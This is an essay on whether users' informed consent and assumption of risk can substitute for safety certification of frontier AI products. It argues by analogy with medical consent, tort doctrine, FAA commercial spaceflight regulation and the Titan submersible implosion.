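# Informed consent and assumption of risk as a basis for governing frontier AI use

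## What consent can do, and what it would mean for it to replace certification

Informed consent is permission given voluntarily by a person who is able to decide and understands the material risks. Doctors and medical researchers ask for it before they operate or test a drug, and sellers of some dangerous activities rely on something similar when they give customers a form to sign. Under the related legal doctrine of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly and voluntarily faces a danger recovers less or no compensation for the resulting harm. Both ideas are relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the products built on them) because companies offer these products to the public under terms that users accept with a click.

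Suppose a company releases a powerful AI product that no regulator or independent body has checked against a safety standard. It sells only to adults, shows them a page about what might go wrong, and lets nobody in who has not ticked a box marked "I understand the risks". The company might want that tick to do any of three jobs:

- make it permissible to expose the user to the danger at all
- move the cost of an injury from the maker to the user
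- excuse the maker from proving, before release, that the product is safe enough

A ticked box is only a risk acknowledgement, a record that the company told someone about a danger. It is evidence of consent, but people can tick the box without consenting to the risk.

Surgery shows that consent can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A patient who agrees to an elective operation permits the surgeon to cut. She knows that surgeons are sometimes careless, but, as the majority pointed out in the Supreme Court of California's *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), that does not mean she agrees to excuse carelessness, and she rightly expects the surgeon to pay for malpractice. No one would accept her signature in place of the surgeon's medical licence, either.

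### When a person has really consented

The usual account of valid consent comes from medicine. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, begin with five elements that the literature largely agrees on: someone discloses the relevant facts, and the person comprehends them, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* has a shorter version, in which valid consent requires sufficient capacity, information and voluntariness.

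Faden and Beauchamp think the five elements describe hospital policy better than they describe consent. Disclosure, for example, is not strictly necessary, because a physician who already understands a procedure she is about to undergo can give well-informed consent without being told anything. By their definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do a particular thing, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They chose "substantial" because they reject the view that true consent is unattainable. By that standard, an AI user would need to know what a language model might do to her, but not how it works.

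Authorisation is the condition that a tick-box most easily misses, because it requires more than compliance. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal; neither has permitted anything. People authorise an act when they knowingly give someone else their own authority to act and accept some responsibility for the result. They can therefore give only the authority they have. The shift of responsibility also assumes that the other party acts without negligence, which fits how surgical patients view malpractice.

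Authorisation can be narrow or broad. A patient might, unusually, authorise her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. Similarly, if a product's maker cannot list all the ways it may fail, a user could in principle accept dangers that nobody has named, provided she understands that she is doing so.

Institutions cannot observe what a person is thinking, so they rely on procedure. Faden and Beauchamp call consent "effective" when it satisfies an institution's rules, and they show that effective consent and autonomous authorisation can each exist without the other. In their hypothetical case, a well-informed nineteen-year-old who has long prepared for the choice agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is legally void. They also cite a North Carolina statute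 that treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not. The statute also validates the consent of a patient who was told nothing, provided a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

Faden and Beauchamp use autonomous authorisation as the moral benchmark for comparing sets of consent rules, but they don't set a minimum standard. Other things equal, the better set produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer people who did authorise, and accepts fewer who did not. A tick-box does well on the second criterion because it rejects almost nobody. But few people read online terms, so it probably accepts a great many who have authorised nothing. Cost and convenience can justify some departure from the benchmark, though they put the burden of proof on whoever defends it.

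Consent first requires competence, or capacity, which separates the people whose consent an institution should seek from those it must protect in some other way. Capacity depends on the task and the time. Someone may be able to consent to a simple procedure but unable to weigh a complicated, high-risk one, and a person in an acute manic phase may be unable to make a decision that she could make at other times. An adults-only rule is a crude test of capacity because it checks only age.

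Applying these conditions to software calls for some caution, because Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and observe that people who deal in contracts and leases tend to say "express written consent". They allow that the concept could extend to any substantially autonomous authorisation, and extending it seems reasonable where a company itself cites the user's understanding as its justification.

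### Why consent counts, and when to override it

The liberal case for respecting a user's consent goes back to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He extended this protection to conduct that affects other people with their free and undeceived agreement, so it can cover both a seller and a willing buyer.

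The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built this into a theory of what the criminal law may forbid. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the theory accepts only three good reasons for a prohibition: wrongful harm to others, wrongful offence to others, and harm that people do to themselves in a substantially nonvoluntary way. Feinberg interprets the first two through the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no wrong. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011), by Gerald Dworkin, states the principle as the claim that conduct to which someone has fully consented cannot wrongfully harm that person.

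A skydiver who breaks a leg has been harmed, but on Feinberg's view nobody has wronged her, so the state has nobody to punish. This bears directly on whether the state should allow a risky activity. It bears much less on who should pay for injuries, because a society may choose to compensate people even when nobody did wrong. Under strict product liability, for example, a maker pays for harm from a defective product without any proof of carelessness. The company can also use Feinberg's view to make a serious but conditional argument against required certification. If the only people in danger are adults who have fully consented, a ban on selling to them without a certificate only protects them from their own choice, and a liberal of Feinberg's kind has no ground for the ban.

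Whether users have "fully" consented depends partly on what they know. Feinberg, as quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism*, let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Pope, in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, regards it as morally uncontroversial, unlike hard paternalism, which restricts substantially voluntary choices. Requiring a waiting period or a comprehension quiz before access to an AI product would be soft paternalism, while refusing access to people who had passed the quiz, for their own good, would be hard paternalism.

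Skipping certification makes the information problem worse, because a company can warn only of dangers it knows about, and the testing required for a certificate is one way to discover them. A defender of tick-box consent can answer that people may knowingly accept ignorance, as a patient does when she leaves every decision to her doctor. This answer seems sound, but it requires a warning that is frank about how much the company has not tested, and "I understand the risks" is an odd statement to ask people to accept under such a warning.

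Unequal bargaining power is another reason to doubt consent, since a person may fully understand a danger and accept it because they have too much to lose by refusing. The jury instructions in the Illinois Courts' *Assumption of Risk* rely on a 1903 decision for the presumption that an employee who takes a job knowing its inherent dangers meets them voluntarily, and add that economic pressure alone does not change this. Yet the same instructions recognise a limited group of statutes, including the federal law on injured railway workers, under which a defendant cannot plead that the victim assumed the risk. Legislators wrote these statutes to protect people they judged less able to protect themselves.

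Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, counts that rule as paternalistic, alongside the refusal to enforce a contract for perpetual servitude, and Pope finds paternalism behind the limits on assumption of risk in tort law, the law of civil injuries. But if a worker who needs the wage is not choosing freely, the statute protects her from the employer's leverage rather than from her own judgement, and Feinberg could accept it. How far this argument applies to AI depends on whether people can realistically do without the product. A hobbyist can, but an employee whose firm requires the tool may have little choice.

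Harm to others is the third main reason for overriding consent, and it applies even when the user's consent is perfect. DeGrazia and Millum treat it as a justification for interfering with someone's actions that is separate from paternalism. A third party is anyone exposed to harm from a product who neither uses it nor agreed to its risks, and the user has no authority to consent on their behalf. Mill's principle therefore favours leaving a willing customer free to accept a danger only while it is confined to her, and supports regulation once it extends to other people.

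### Assumption of risk: who pays afterwards

If a user is injured and sues, the dispute will mostly be about money. Justice Frankfurter complained in 1943 that lawyers used the phrase "assumption of risk" for "different and sometimes contradictory ideas", and courts have since tried to distinguish them. According to Spengler and Connaughton, most American jurisdictions recognise an express and an implied form, and divide the implied form into primary and secondary.

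In express assumption of risk, the plaintiff agrees in advance that the defendant owes them no legal duty. The agreement is usually a waiver, a contract term by which a person gives up the right to sue for specified harm. According to the Illinois Courts, it can cover the defendant's negligence as well as the dangers of the activity itself. However, courts test such terms and refuse to enforce some of them.

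Implied assumption of risk involves no such agreement, so courts look to the activity and the plaintiff's conduct. Primary assumption of risk covers dangers inherent in the activity. The defendant has no duty to protect the plaintiff from them, so the claim fails entirely. Secondary assumption of risk covers a danger that the defendant created by breaching a duty and that the plaintiff knowingly encountered. It once defeated the claim too, but where courts now divide losses by fault, it only reduces the award. If a jury values the injury at $100,000 and assigns the plaintiff a fifth of the responsibility, she receives $80,000.

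*Knight v. Jewett* is the leading California case on assumption of risk. Kendra Knight lost a finger after a collision in a casual game of touch football at a Super Bowl party, having told Michael Jewett one play earlier not to play so rough. The Supreme Court of California asked what duty Jewett owed her, given the nature of the game, rather than what she had known or agreed to. The majority used skiing as an example. A resort need not flatten moguls, the bumps on a run, because they are part of the sport, and even a novice who has never heard of them cannot recover for falling on one. The resort must, however, keep its towropes in working order, and a skier who knows that it has been careless with them in the past can still recover when one fails. Justice Kennard, dissenting, would have based the defence on consent, treating a person who reasonably goes ahead despite a known risk as having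 agreed to it. The majority replied that this agreement was a fiction, and that her approach would make a defendant's liability depend on private expectations the defendant could not discover.

In Illinois, by contrast, primary assumption of risk applies only to employees and to people whose contractual duties expose them to an inherent hazard, and the defendant must prove that the plaintiff actually knew of the specific danger and appreciated it. The same ticked box could therefore be useful evidence for a defendant in Illinois but close to irrelevant to the primary form of the doctrine in California.

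California has applied assumption of risk outside sport. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), the state's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who fractured her wrist on a bumper car ride. If a court ever extended the doctrine to AI products, the parties would presumably fight over which failures are inherent risks, meaning dangers that nobody can remove without changing what the activity is. An occasional wrong answer might qualify. A safety filter that the company had allowed to lapse looks much more like poor maintenance, which the doctrine does not excuse.

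### What a certificate adds

Safety certification, as a possible alternative to consent, is a finding by a regulator or independent body, made before use, that a product meets a stated safety standard. It does not depend on the user. This definition is slightly broader than the one in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, because it allows a regulator to issue the certification. The standard defines certification as a third party's statement that a product has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. "Third party" here means a body independent of the supplier and without a user's interest in the product, not an injured bystander. A statement by the supplier itself is called a "declaration", and checks by an outside consultant whom the supplier controls still count as the supplier's own.

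*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the steps of certification. Someone sets the requirements, and assessors gather evidence by testing, inspection or audit. After a decision that the evidence is good enough, the certifier issues a statement, which it may back with continued surveillance of the product. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the certifier can later suspend or withdraw the statement.

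A certificate is only as useful as the standard behind it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that passes a test of its cord when nobody has tested the heating element. A general-purpose model can fail in many ways that a test might not cover, and a company could fairly object that a weak certificate would reassure people more than it protected them. Certification does not guarantee compensation either; ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee by itself. Still, certification provides evidence about the product from someone other than its seller, which no number of signed consent forms can provide.

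Governments do not issue a general safety certificate for frontier models, so consent has no existing certificate to replace. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a federal bill to require approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. For now, therefore, consent would "replace" certification by serving as the reason for not requiring it. A company that gives this reason has to show that everyone its product endangers has validly agreed, or explain why people who have not agreed should go without the evidence that certification would provide.

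## Commercial spaceflight: passengers consent while the public is protected by licence

In the United States, a company can sell a seat on a spacecraft that no regulator has certified as safe for passengers. Private companies first flew a person into space in 2004, and by May 2025 they had flown 51 missions with people on board under US licences or permits. Some of these missions went into orbit, and others were suborbital, reaching space without circling the Earth. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launches, but Congress has barred it, with a few exceptions, from regulating the safety of the people on board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). Companies must instead tell passengers about the dangers and obtain their consent.

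The bar does not cover people on the ground, who have not consented to the risk. To protect them, the FAA refuses to license a launch that would put them in too much danger. The government therefore accepts consent in place of a certificate for passengers but not for the public.

### What the passenger hears and signs

The consent rules are in part 460 of the federal aviation and space regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006). They apply to "space flight participants", meaning people on board who are neither crew nor government astronauts. Before a company takes payment from a passenger or agrees to fly her, it must tell her the following in writing, in terms that someone with no special training can readily understand:

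- every known hazard that could kill, seriously injure or disable her
- that there are also hazards nobody knows about
- that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people
- how many people have flown in space, how many of them died or suffered serious injuries, and how many flights failed catastrophically
- how often the company's own vehicle has flown, what serious mishaps it has had, and whether the company took corrective action

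The company must also tell the passenger that she can request more information about past accidents, and must let her ask questions orally. She then signs and dates a consent form that names the specific launch vehicle and states that she understands the risk and is on board voluntarily.

This is far more demanding than ticking a box. The item about unknown hazards is particularly useful for a new technology because it extends the passenger's consent to dangers nobody has identified.

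The FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a draft advisory circular from May 2025, describes one acceptable way to follow the rules but is not binding. Under this guidance, a refundable deposit does not count as payment, so a customer can reserve a seat, read the disclosures later and get her money back if she declines to sign. If a mishap worsens the safety record after she signs, the company should tell her before launch. The company should also review the anomalies on each flight, even when nobody was hurt, to see whether the consent document needs updating.

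The operator has to make the disclosures itself rather than leave them to, say, a ticket agent, because only the operator has complete and current knowledge of the hazards. On the FAA's sample form, the passenger initials each hazard, as well as the statements about unknown hazards and the lack of certification.

The FAA does not accept consent from anyone under 18, or from a parent on the minor's behalf. According to the circular, a parent's permission cannot make up for the minor's inability to be informed, given the risks. This is stricter than medicine, where parents routinely consent to treatment for their children, but spaceflight, unlike treatment for a sick child, is not a necessity.

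The regime does less to ensure that passengers are well informed. Operators need only describe hazards "at a general system level". If there is a hazard in a rocket engine's turbo pump, the FAA advises the operator to state only that the propulsion system has a hazard. This protects trade secrets and avoids breaching export controls, and most passengers would gain little from details about impeller blades. But an engineer advising a passenger might want those details, and the operator has no duty to provide them.

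Part 460 also does not require the company to estimate the passenger's chance of dying. It requires counts of past flights and failures, which are weak evidence about the safety of a vehicle that has flown only a few times. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed during a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. No other commercial flight with people on board had failed catastrophically by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, which puts the failure rate at 2.78% for suborbital missions (one in 36) and zero for orbital ones. With one failure in 36 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. That calculation also assumes that quite different rockets have the same failure rate. A passenger could therefore understand the disclosure fully and still have little idea how dangerous her flight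 is.

The safety totals also depend on how flights are counted. Under the draft circular, a vehicle's record starts with its verification flights, so a company can leave out earlier development tests. If the crew escapes unhurt from an exploding rocket, the flight does not count as a catastrophic failure in the national statistics, although the operator must list it as an incident in the vehicle's own record. These choices are defensible, and the FAA gives a reason for each, but a passenger who sees only the totals will not know what they leave out.

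Nobody has to check that the passenger understands the risks. The FAA describes the opportunity to ask questions as another "cognizance test", but the passenger can decline to ask any, and the company can then skip the discussion. The signed form is therefore still a risk acknowledgement, although a much better one than most. In other respects, the buyers are good candidates for valid consent, because they are adults, have time to think, and can easily turn down a trip they would be taking for fun.

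The crew differ from passengers because they fly to earn a living. Part 460 requires the company to tell them only that the government has not certified the vehicle. They may well know more about the spacecraft than any passenger, but the regulations do not guarantee it. The one person who has died on a US commercial spaceflight was a crew member.

### Tests and training that a passenger cannot waive

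An operator must test its spacecraft before carrying passengers, even if they have given signed consent. Section 460.17 requires the operator to verify, including through flight testing, that the vehicle's hardware and software work together in a real operational environment. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, no passenger may be on board until the agency has confirmed that the operator has met this rule. The agency also checks before launch that the operator has met the consent requirements.

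In the presentation *Overview of FAA Commercial Human Space Flight (HSF) Regulations*, Wong (2024), a senior official in the agency's commercial space office, gives two reasons for keeping passengers off test flights. The operator needs to build up a safety record that it can disclose, and a passenger might distract the crew from protecting the public. Every passenger must also train for fire, smoke, loss of cabin pressure and emergency exit. Wong justifies this too by the danger to other people, since an untrained passenger might get in the crew's way.

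Congress left the FAA little authority to protect passengers for their own sake. The agency can regulate the crew because it treats them as part of the system that keeps the vehicle away from populated areas, and passengers benefit when their needs match the crew's. For example, the operator must keep the air fit to sustain life throughout the inhabited parts of the vehicle, because everyone breathes the same air. But the rule requiring a backup oxygen supply mentions only the flight crew. Passengers do not have to pass a medical examination; the FAA only recommends that a doctor evaluate their medical history.

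Flight verification resembles safety certification in that a regulator checks something about the vehicle before the public uses it. However, the operator has to show only that the vehicle performs as intended, and the rule sets no limit on the danger to people inside. Still, consent does not replace all independent checking in spaceflight. The 2014 crash happened during testing, before Virgin Galactic had begun carrying customers, and a rule that keeps customers off test flights protects them in a way that a longer warning would not.

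Instead of relying on its astronauts' consent, NASA requires companies that want to carry them to show, through a probabilistic risk assessment, that their design meets a "loss of crew" threshold of 1 in 270. The same spacecraft can then carry tourists, but its operator must still tell them that the government has not certified it as safe for them, because NASA's certification covers only government astronauts. At least some spacecraft can therefore be certified for the safety of the people inside, but a tourism company may not be able to afford this, since NASA is a large customer that can pay for the extra work.

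### How much danger the licence allows for everyone else

The limits that protect the public are in section 450.101, part of the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*. For each launch, the operator must show that:

- the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 0.0001 (1 × 10⁻⁴)
- no individual member of the public faces more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty

The second limit stops an operator from concentrating the danger on a few people who live under the flight path. Workers at neighbouring launch sites have looser limits of 0.0002 expected casualties in total and a 1 in 100,000 chance for each person. The operator must also keep aircraft out of any area where the chance of dangerous debris hitting one would exceed 1 in a million. The same limits apply separately to re-entry from orbit.

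To calculate expected casualties, an analyst lists the ways in which a flight could fail, multiplies the probability of each failure by the average number of people it would hurt, and adds up the results. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

| Failure | Probability | Average casualties if it happens | Expected casualties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Break-up over farmland | 1 in 200 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
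| Break-up over a town | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.00008 |
| Total | | | 0.00013 |

The total is above the limit of 0.0001, so the operator may not launch. Suppose it moves the flight path towards the edge of the town, where a break-up would hurt 0.2 people on average. The second row falls to 0.00002 and the total to 0.00007, which is within the limit. If every launch were exactly at the limit, 10,000 launches would cause one public casualty on average.

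This sum excludes the people on board. Moving the flight path in the example does not make them any safer, and the launch would still be lawful if the rocket had a 1 in 20 chance of killing them, provided the debris fell somewhere empty. The law treats passengers so differently from the public because passengers consent. In principle, the same method could apply to an AI agent that endangers people who never agreed to its use, if anyone could estimate the probabilities.

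A low average risk can still include a small chance of a disaster, so the regulations add a separate test for high-consequence events. An operator can pass by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure, *if it happened*, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator does not control. The break-up near the town would cause 0.2, which is 200 times the limit, so the operator would need a system for aborting the flight before it threatens the town, or a record of reliability that satisfies the FAA.

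These protections may soon change. One proposal in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, a November 2026 press release from the US Department of Transportation, would define when aborting a flight is not mandatory and let operators switch the abort capability on and off during flight. The department says its changes reduce burdens without compromising safety standards. Whether or not that is right, people under the flight path have a stronger claim than passengers to have these proposals scrutinised, because they cannot protect themselves by refusing to sign a consent form.

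### Who pays after an accident

Under the eCFR's *Financial Responsibility* (2006), licensed operators must also normally buy enough liability insurance to cover the "maximum probable loss", which the FAA calculates for each licensed activity. For harm to outsiders, this is the largest loss that the agency can reasonably expect, counting only losses with a probability of at least one in ten million. The required cover is capped at $500 million or the most that the world market offers at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower.

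If claims against a licensed operator exceed the required insurance, the federal government pays up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, provided Congress approves the money. A bystander can therefore still seek compensation even if the accident would bankrupt the company. But this means taxpayers, most of whom will never fly on a commercial spacecraft, share the financial risk of a passenger's choice with her and the company.

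The passenger cannot claim on this policy for her injuries, because the insurance regulations exclude passengers and crew from the definition of a third party. She and the operator must also sign a reciprocal waiver, giving up claims against each other "regardless of fault". If the government is involved in the launch, she must sign a similar waiver with it. The waivers cover ordinary carelessness but not wilful misconduct.

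The waiver goes well beyond the inherent risks of spaceflight. Unlike the skier in *Knight v. Jewett* whose towrope fails, a space passenger gives up her claim for the operator's carelessness. She cannot negotiate better terms, because the waiver is a condition of the operator's licence. In return, the operator cannot sue her if she damages a spacecraft worth far more than she owns. This benefits her, although most passengers would probably choose a different benefit. Under the printed regulation, the waiver between passenger and operator would expire in September 2025 unless Congress acted, but Congress extended it to September 30, 2028, in the defence bill of December 2024.

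Several states also protect spaceflight companies. Virginia's Space Flight Liability and Immunity Act of 2007 frees a company from liability for passenger injuries that result from the risks of spaceflight, and Florida, New Mexico, Texas, Colorado and California have passed similar laws. In Virginia, the company is immune only if it has informed the passenger as the law requires and obtained her consent. It loses the immunity if it injures her intentionally or through gross negligence that shows wilful or wanton disregard for her safety.

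Making immunity conditional on disclosure is sensible, since a company that gives passengers an inadequate warning loses that protection. It is less clear how the state exception for gross negligence would interact with the federal waiver, which excludes only wilful misconduct. No passenger has died on a US commercial spaceflight, so courts have had little occasion to decide.

### Home-built aircraft: consent without paying customers

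Under an older arrangement, the FAA issues experimental certificates to aeroplanes that people build at home for education or recreation, without holding their designs to the standards for factory-built models. A placard must warn passengers that the aircraft is amateur-built and does not comply with the federal safety regulations for standard aircraft, and the pilot must tell them that it is experimental. The builder may fly only in an assigned test area until the aircraft has proved controllable. Section 91.319 of the aviation regulations also bars the owner from carrying people for compensation or hire. The owner can therefore give a friend who accepts the risk a free ride, but cannot sell that ride to a stranger, even with the same warning. This limit makes some sense, because a seller has a reason to play down the danger and to fly as many strangers as possible. For spaceflight, Congress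 took the opposite view of payment and allowed companies to charge passengers for risky flights, so the passengers' protection depends much more on the disclosure rules.

### The "learning period"

Congress created the ban on passenger safety rules in the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. It was meant to last eight years, so that a young industry could gain flight experience before regulators wrote rules for it. The ban is known in the field as the "learning period" or the "moratorium". While it lasts, the FAA can restrict a design feature or operating practice only if it has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. The SpaceShipTwo crash met this test, but the FAA issued no new rules in response, and the federal accident investigators did not recommend any.

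The ban was originally due to last eight years, until December 2012. Early that year, according to the trade publication SpaceNews, Congress extended it to October 2015 after companies argued that delays in building their vehicles had left little flight experience to base rules on. An act of 2015 moved the date to 2023, and several shorter extensions followed. In 2024, one bill in Congress would have kept the ban until October 2031, and another would have added five years. The defence bill of that December extended it to January 1, 2028, when it will have lasted 23 years.

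Part of the case for the ban rests on liberty. George Nield, who then led the FAA's commercial space office, told SpaceNews that participants "should be free to make their own decisions about individual risk". This is close to Feinberg's position, and it would be a reason to keep the ban permanently, at least for passengers who understand the risks. But the companies' main arguments are about timing and cost.

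COMSTAC (2022), a committee of industry advisers to the FAA, argued that certification would impose an "outsized financial burden" because a space company operates only a handful of vehicles and flies them rarely. Such a company cannot spread the cost of certification over hundreds of aircraft, as an airliner manufacturer can. The committee considered informed consent "imperative to industry survival" until flights become routine and numerous. This is a serious argument against aviation-style certification, but a weaker one against having any passenger safety rules, since a regulator could set a few basic requirements that cost much less.

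Companies also worry that early rules would lock in early designs. A senior SpaceX executive warned that such rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and hold back technology that would make flights safer. The vehicles range from a winged craft dropped from a carrier aircraft to a capsule on top of a rocket, so a detailed rule written for one might be useless for another. The FAA responds that it would write performance-based rules, which set a result and let each company decide how to achieve it.

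The best evidence against the learning period is that companies have made only modest progress on the voluntary safety standards Congress wanted them to develop during it. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) collects several assessments. In 2023, the FAA described progress on the standards as "not as advanced as expected", and in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that work on standards for human safety "has been slow". The RAND Corporation, which carried out an independent review that Congress required, recommended in 2023 letting the learning period expire.

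RAND did not find that the moratorium itself had supported the development of standards. It accepted that companies have a strong commercial reason to avoid accidents, but noted that new entrants may lack expertise, that safety measures cost money, and that companies may not want to share mishap data with competitors. A passenger's consent does not address this last problem, because even a fully informed customer of one company gains nothing from a near miss that another company has kept secret.

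In a 2023 report, the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. COMSTAC disagreed, and doubted that the agency had the staff or money to regulate passenger safety on top of its existing work. In April 2025, a rulemaking committee that the FAA had set up to gather industry advice also favored waiting. It found no "urgent need for a new safety framework" in an industry that "remains in an early development phase", and suggested that slow progress on standards might simply match the industry's slow growth.

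That explanation is plausible, since companies flew nobody in most years before 2018. It has become less convincing as flights have increased, with more missions between 2021 and May 2025 than in the previous 17 years. The larger problem is that nobody has defined what would count as ready. The FAA has published indicators of readiness but acknowledges that they have no specific, measurable metrics. COMSTAC's test was that flights should be routine and frequent, which it estimated "could take decades", so a temporary exemption could last that long. If AI companies ask for a learning period, lawmakers would do well to agree at the start on the conditions for ending it.

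Passengers will probably depend on consent for some time even if Congress lets the ban lapse. The FAA cannot generally propose passenger safety rules before January 2028, and in 2023 it expected the process to take about five years from the first meetings with industry to a final rule. It may now move faster because it has already consulted the industry, but it would still have to draft the rules, take public comments and probably weigh costs against benefits. An accident could bring rules sooner, because the FAA is already allowed to regulate in response to a death on board. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of those involved in the debate would rather regulators write rules methodically beforehand than hurriedly after people have died.

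## The Titan submersible: a signed waiver without independent checks

A US space company must give its passengers a list of specific facts and fly its vehicle without them first. OceanGate, an American company that sold dives to the wreck of the Titanic, did neither properly. Its customers signed a waiver and boarded a submersible, the Titan, that no regulator or independent body had certified. On June 18, 2023, it imploded about 3,300 metres down in the North Atlantic, killing all five people inside: three passengers, an expert on the Titanic, and the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was also OceanGate's chief executive.

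The Titan case is about as close as real life comes to relying on consent alone. Investigators have documented it in detail in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (June 2026). These reports let us compare what the company told its passengers with what it knew and what it could have found out.

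### What the passengers signed

OceanGate's *Waiver and Release of Liability Agreement* (2023), which the Coast Guard published as hearing exhibit CG-035, is four pages long and admirably blunt in some ways. The passenger acknowledges that the submersible is "experimental", that no regulatory body has approved or certified it, and that any failure under extreme pressure could kill her. She may decline any dive, but she accepts all risks, "both known and unknown", and gives up her claims and her family's, even if the company's negligence causes the injury.

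On paper, the waiver covers much of what a space passenger must be told, including the number of previous trips. Its main omission is the vehicle's record of mishaps and what the company did about them, which turned out to be what a Titan passenger most needed to know.

Company videos show the passengers on the last dive signing their waivers aboard the support ship, on the way to the wreck. A place on the 2023 expedition cost $250,000, and a customer who cancelled within 180 days of the start lost all of it. OceanGate had emailed a draft waiver to customers before the 2022 expedition, but the investigators could not establish whether the 2023 passengers had seen one. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the company deliberately timed the signing to put pressure on people who had already paid and travelled. This weakens the claim that the passengers agreed voluntarily, although people who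 can spend $250,000 on a dive can probably also afford to lose that money by withdrawing.

### "Mission specialists" on a vessel with no flag

Under Coast Guard rules, a submersible needs a certificate of inspection to carry even one paying passenger. The agency certifies passenger submersibles only to a depth of 150 feet (46 metres), so a trip to the Titanic could not qualify. For its earlier submersibles, OceanGate used a category meant for oceanographic research vessels, which may carry scientists with very little oversight. It called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and passed some of their payments through a non-profit foundation. Some customers helped with chores such as bolting on the submersible's dome, but many did little or no scientific work. The Coast Guard concluded that they were passengers for hire.

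OceanGate sought neither the certificate nor the research designation for Titan. In 2019, it asked about registering the vessel in the Bahamas, but did not pursue this after learning that Titan would need approval from a classification society, an organisation that sets technical standards for vessels and surveys them. Titan therefore operated without registration, classification or inspection. It dived in international waters, where the safety guidelines of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, are voluntary for passenger submersibles. Canada's transport department knew that Titan was operating from St. John's, Newfoundland, but did not know that it was unregistered and did not oversee it.

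This history limits what the case can show about consent as public policy. Congress chose to rely on consent for space passengers, whereas OceanGate, in the Coast Guard's view, was breaking US law. The company had a reasonable complaint about the 150-foot limit. Industry leaders told investigators that the limit discouraged new operations and might tempt operators to evade the rules. But registering in the Bahamas would have allowed independent engineers to examine the hull, and OceanGate abandoned that option.

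### What the company said and what investigators found

Besides the waiver, customers signed OceanGate's *2023 Titanic MS Crew Agreement* (2022), and many heard Rush describe the vessel himself. Here are some of the company's statements beside the Coast Guard's findings:

| What OceanGate told customers | What the Coast Guard found |
|---|---|
| The vessel had made "fewer than 90 dives", 13 of them to the depth of the Titanic (waiver) | The hull in use had made only 35 dives, including those 13. The company was also counting 49 dives by an earlier hull, which it had scrapped |
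| Titan was "extensively tested" (crew agreement) | Before the hull carried passengers to the Titanic, its test dives numbered 11 and went no deeper than 170 metres |
| Sensors would give ample warning of a hull failure (Rush) | Nobody had established reliable warning thresholds, and three of the eight acoustic sensors were probably not working |
| The 2019 expedition was off because the support ship had withdrawn (letter) | The company had also found a large crack in the first hull |

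Deep-diving submersibles usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, and each dive squeezed and released it. OceanGate tested the second hull four times in a pressure chamber, mainly to show that it could withstand the pressure at the Titanic's depth. But surviving a few cycles does not show how many more a hull can take, and the company never tested a full-size hull to failure. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate therefore did not know how long the hull would last under repeated dives. The NTSB found that the company also did not know the hull's actual strength, which was probably much lower than its target.

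OceanGate relied instead on acoustic sensors to detect damage and on gauges to measure strain, or how much the hull deformed. These recorded the crucial event on July 15, 2022, when people inside Titan and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang near the end of dive 80. Both US investigations attribute the damage to delamination, in which layers of the carbon fibre separate.

Until then, strain at one gauge had changed in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, the line bent at depths shallower than 500 metres, a sign that the hull was no longer responding to pressure in the same way. OceanGate had these readings but plotted them against time rather than depth, which hid the change. The director of engineering noticed a shift in a few sensors and told Rush, but nobody with authority over safety on the expedition had the expertise to interpret it. Rush decided that the submersible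 had probably moved in its frame, and the company went on taking passengers down.

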